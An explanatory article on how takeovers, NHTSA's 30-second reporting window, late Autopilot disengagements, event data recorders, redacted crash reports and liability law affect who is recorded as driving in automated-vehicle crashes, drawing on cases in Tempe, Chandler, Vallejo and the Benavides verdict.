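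The software may be at fault in some of those situations. If it lets the car drift towards another car in the next lane and the safety driver grabs the wheel too late, the crash is counted under intentional disengagements, even though the software created the conflict before the person took control.

Successful takeovers are also missing from the data, because companies report crashes but not near misses. Suppose safety drivers take over in 100 situations where the car would otherwise have sideswiped someone, and prevent the collision in 92 of them. Only the other eight would appear in NHTSA's table, as collisions after a takeover. The table would look the same if the drivers had caused all eight by swerving when the software would have avoided a collision.

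Espeland states that the figures are descriptive and not meant as claims about safety. To measure the effect of takeovers, researchers would need records of every takeover, including those after which nothing happened, and a simulation of each one with the software left in control. Schwall's team came closest to doing this. A crash database would not include the 27 collisions that Waymo's test drivers appear to have prevented.

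## Who was driving, on record and in law, when control changed just before the crash?

In Tempe in 2018, the safety driver turned the wheel at the last moment, which nominally put her in control at impact, although Uber's software had set the car's speed and path throughout the approach. Whether the system was engaged at impact is therefore a poor test of what caused a crash.

The test can also wrongly attribute a crash to the software. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man* describes the car as being in driver-assistance mode. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver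 overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as an override of Full Self-Driving.

### The 30-second window

In the US, a company must report a qualifying crash even if its automated system was switched off just before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies if the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. At 35 mph (56 km/h), a car covers about 470 m in 30 seconds, so the window normally includes the whole approach to a junction.

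This version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. It kept the window but replaced the old one-day and ten-day reports with a single five-day deadline, according to Mondaq. The deadline applies if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an airbag, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For an ADS, it also applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies report some less serious ADS crashes monthly, but don't have to report Level 2 crashes that cause only minor damage.

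In May 2026, after fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds on the grounds that a handover takes time and drivers may be confused about which functions are on. The order is due to run until April 2028, but the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It declined to make companies report near misses, so the data will still exclude successful takeovers.

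Confusion about which functions are on has caused crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the end of its investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel hard enough to override it. The cruise control stayed on, and in 43 of them the crash came less than 5 seconds later. Software was controlling the speed and nobody was knowingly steering, so neither "automated" nor "manual" describes these crashes accurately.

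A crash's falling within the reporting window doesn't determine who was at fault. A crash still counts if the driver took control 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light. NHTSA uses the reports to pick out crashes worth investigating, and has to establish separately who or what caused them.

### Autopilot's last second

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (June 2022) reports that in 16 crashes where Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. In most of the crashes the car warned of a collision just beforehand, and in about half its automatic emergency braking came on.

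That is too late for most people to take over. Any count limited to crashes with Autopilot on at impact could miss many such cases. Futurism concluded that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot. That doubt is reasonable when a report gives only whether Autopilot was on at impact.

However, the finding does not prove that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to escape blame, or that the company recorded these crashes as manual driving. NHTSA did not say what triggered the shutdowns. Some may have followed emergency braking or the driver grabbing the wheel at the last moment.

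The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* took the finding to mean that Autopilot quit within the last second in at least 16 separate cases. NHTSA gave only an average, which doesn't show that every shutdown came that late. Fifteen shutdowns half a second before impact and one 8 seconds before would also average just under a second.

The late shutdowns probably weren't the main cause of these crashes either. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, even though the cars had detected hands on the wheel. All 16 crashes happened on highways without cross traffic, so they don't show how often Autopilot shuts off this late in a city.

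### Chandler, May 2018

Police can also record the wrong driving mode. At about noon on 4 May 2018, a Honda driver in Chandler, Arizona, ran a red light at about 40 mph (64 km/h). Chandler Police Department's *Crash Illustrates the Dangers of Red Light Runners* (2018) puts the Honda about 180 feet (55 m) from the junction when the light turned red. The driver could have stopped in that distance with ordinary braking, at 2.9 m/s². Instead, the Honda entered the junction, swerved to avoid a vehicle crossing on green, went over the median and hit a Waymo minivan that was slowing for its own red light.

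Insurance Journal reports that police first said the minivan was in autonomous mode with a person in the driver's seat, but later said it was in manual mode. The test driver went to hospital, and police cited the Honda driver for running a red light.

The correction changed what the crash could show about Waymo's software, though not who started the conflict. Neither account gives the length of time the minivan had been in manual mode. If the test driver had been driving for several minutes, the crash is not evidence about the software. If she had taken over 5 seconds before the crash, the software's behaviour before that might matter, and today's 30-second rule would require a report.

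NHTSA says some companies have also misclassified systems in their reports, listing Level 2 systems as ADS or ADS as Level 2. The agency now sorts its public crash charts by the type of system engaged before the crash began.

### Vallejo, October 2026

At about 2.35am on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told the California Highway Patrol that FSD was on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, the patrol's first review of the dashcam video found that the car was doing about 70 mph when the man walked into its path from the right. The brakes came on and the car veered left, but its right front hit him. At least one other vehicle appears to have struck him afterwards.

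The video shows what the car did but not who or what controlled it. FSD or the driver could have done both the braking and the steering, or the car's emergency braking might have slowed it while the driver steered. CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* describes "the car" as braking and trying to avoid the man, and readers could easily take "the car" to mean the software.

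*وفاة رجل سبعيني في حادث تسلا تثير مخاوف جديدة بشأن القيادة الذاتية*, an article on the Egyptian site El Balad, notes that it is unclear whether the human or the system carried out the manoeuvre. It attributes its description of the braking to a company statement, but the wording closely matches the highway patrol's, so the description probably isn't Tesla's own.

The timing of the braking might indicate whether the software or the driver braked. If the car braked within 0.3 seconds of the man entering its lane, it was more likely the software, because a person usually needs longer to take over. If the car braked later, it could have been either. Even the earlier braking could have been the driver's, since an alert driver could have noticed the man while he was still crossing the lanes to the right.

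### The data that would settle it

Investigators would need the car's own records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Whether the driver's foot was on it; brake pressure alone rises whoever is braking |
| Force on the steering wheel | Whether the driver or the car's steering motor began the swerve |
| Accelerator pedal | Whether the driver was overriding the car's speed, as in Katy |
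| FSD log | When FSD switched off, if it did, and what triggered it |
| Emergency braking log | Whether this separate system slowed the car |

The records have to share a clock and be detailed enough to show the order of events. A recorder that stores only two readings a second may not show that the software started braking 0.3 seconds before the driver pressed the pedal.

Haling (2026), in *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols*, reports that an amended US rule on event data recorders, the devices that store data from the last seconds before a crash, took effect on 17 June 2026. Manufacturers have to phase in longer or more detailed pre-crash recording between September 2028 and September 2031, so many cars on the road will lack it for years.

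Companies don't always receive the data either. In 2024, NHTSA found that Tesla got data mainly from crashes that set off a car's airbags, seat-belt tensioners or pedestrian-protection bonnet. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of US crashes reported to police. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also stop the data from reaching Tesla.

### What outsiders can read

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Whether the automation was engaged stays public, but a company would normally use the written description to explain who braked and when.

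A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025 shows the effect. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the police account to Tesla's report to NHTSA. A Tesla Model 3 had failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In its report, Tesla gave the engagement status as "Verified Engaged" and said it held data from the car's recorder, but it redacted the three fields.

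Lambert takes the status as confirmation that driver assistance was on. But NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the public part of the report doesn't rule out that the driver had taken over before the stop sign. It also doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot, which affects how it should have handled a stop sign.

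NHTSA receives the full text and can ask for more data, so redaction limits researchers, journalists and bereaved families more than it limits the agency. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA said federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked confidential. It rejected calls for independent checks on the reports because the checks would delay the information and add work. Companies that report late or untruthfully face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

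### Responsibility after a takeover

In California, a driver using Level 2 assistance is responsible for driving safely whether or not the software is steering, according to NDTV. A week before the Vallejo crash, after a Tesla hit a patrol car in Fairfield, the highway patrol reminded drivers that FSD does not relieve them of this duty (UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California*, relaying The Verge). A driver who takes over late therefore already had this duty before the takeover.

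Having the duty doesn't make the Vallejo driver guilty of anything. Someone walking across a dark freeway may not leave any driver enough time to react, so whether he was watching the road matters more than whether he or FSD pressed the brakes. Police in the Seattle area reasoned this way in 2024, after a Tesla using FSD killed a motorcyclist. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Police* (2024) reports that they arrested the driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide because he admitted looking at his phone.

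The UK has chosen a different rule for cars that officially count as self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The car may issue a transition demand, which gives the person a set period to take control. The immunity lasts until they take over or the period runs out. The car must keep driving safely during that period and handle the situation safely if nobody takes over. Drivers of Level 2 cars get no such immunity. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

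If someone ran a red light in front of a British self-driving car, a user-in-charge who did nothing would keep their immunity. One who grabbed the wheel a second before impact would become the driver and be answerable for their driving from then on. A prosecutor would still have to show that this driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver, which would be hard after a one-second emergency. Even so, the rule makes the exact time of the takeover legally important.

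Juries in US civil cases can divide the blame. The best-known example is the Benavides case in Florida, which tested whether a driver's inattention clears the manufacturer, though it involved no disputed late takeover. In April 2019, George McGee bent down to pick up his phone while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), relaying Electrek, reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

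Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation. A manufacturers' association said the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

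### Is it fair to blame the person?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A supervising driver can easily end up in this position. The software handles the approach, the driver has a second or less to correct its mistake, and the driver is then recorded as the person in control.

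The usual reply is that the driver had to watch the road long before that last second. Anyone who switches on Level 2 assistance agrees to do so, and a safety driver is paid to do it. If they were looking at a phone, they gave up the time they needed to react.

How well each argument fits depends on how long the danger was visible. NHTSA measured this for 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path:

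| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least 5 seconds to react, so the reply is convincing in those cases. In the eight fastest, NHTSA thought that even an attentive driver might only have made the impact less severe, so it would be unfair to blame the driver for not preventing the crash.

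Even where drivers had enough time to react, the manufacturer may share the blame. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged, and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep their attention on the road. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off when drivers adjusted the wheel, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled the cars and accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA had argued in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

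More cases fall towards the bottom of the table in city driving, because red-light runners and children behind parked cars often give less than two seconds' clear warning. A supervising driver who was watching properly and still couldn't stop has done what they agreed to do, even if the log shows their foot on the brake at impact.
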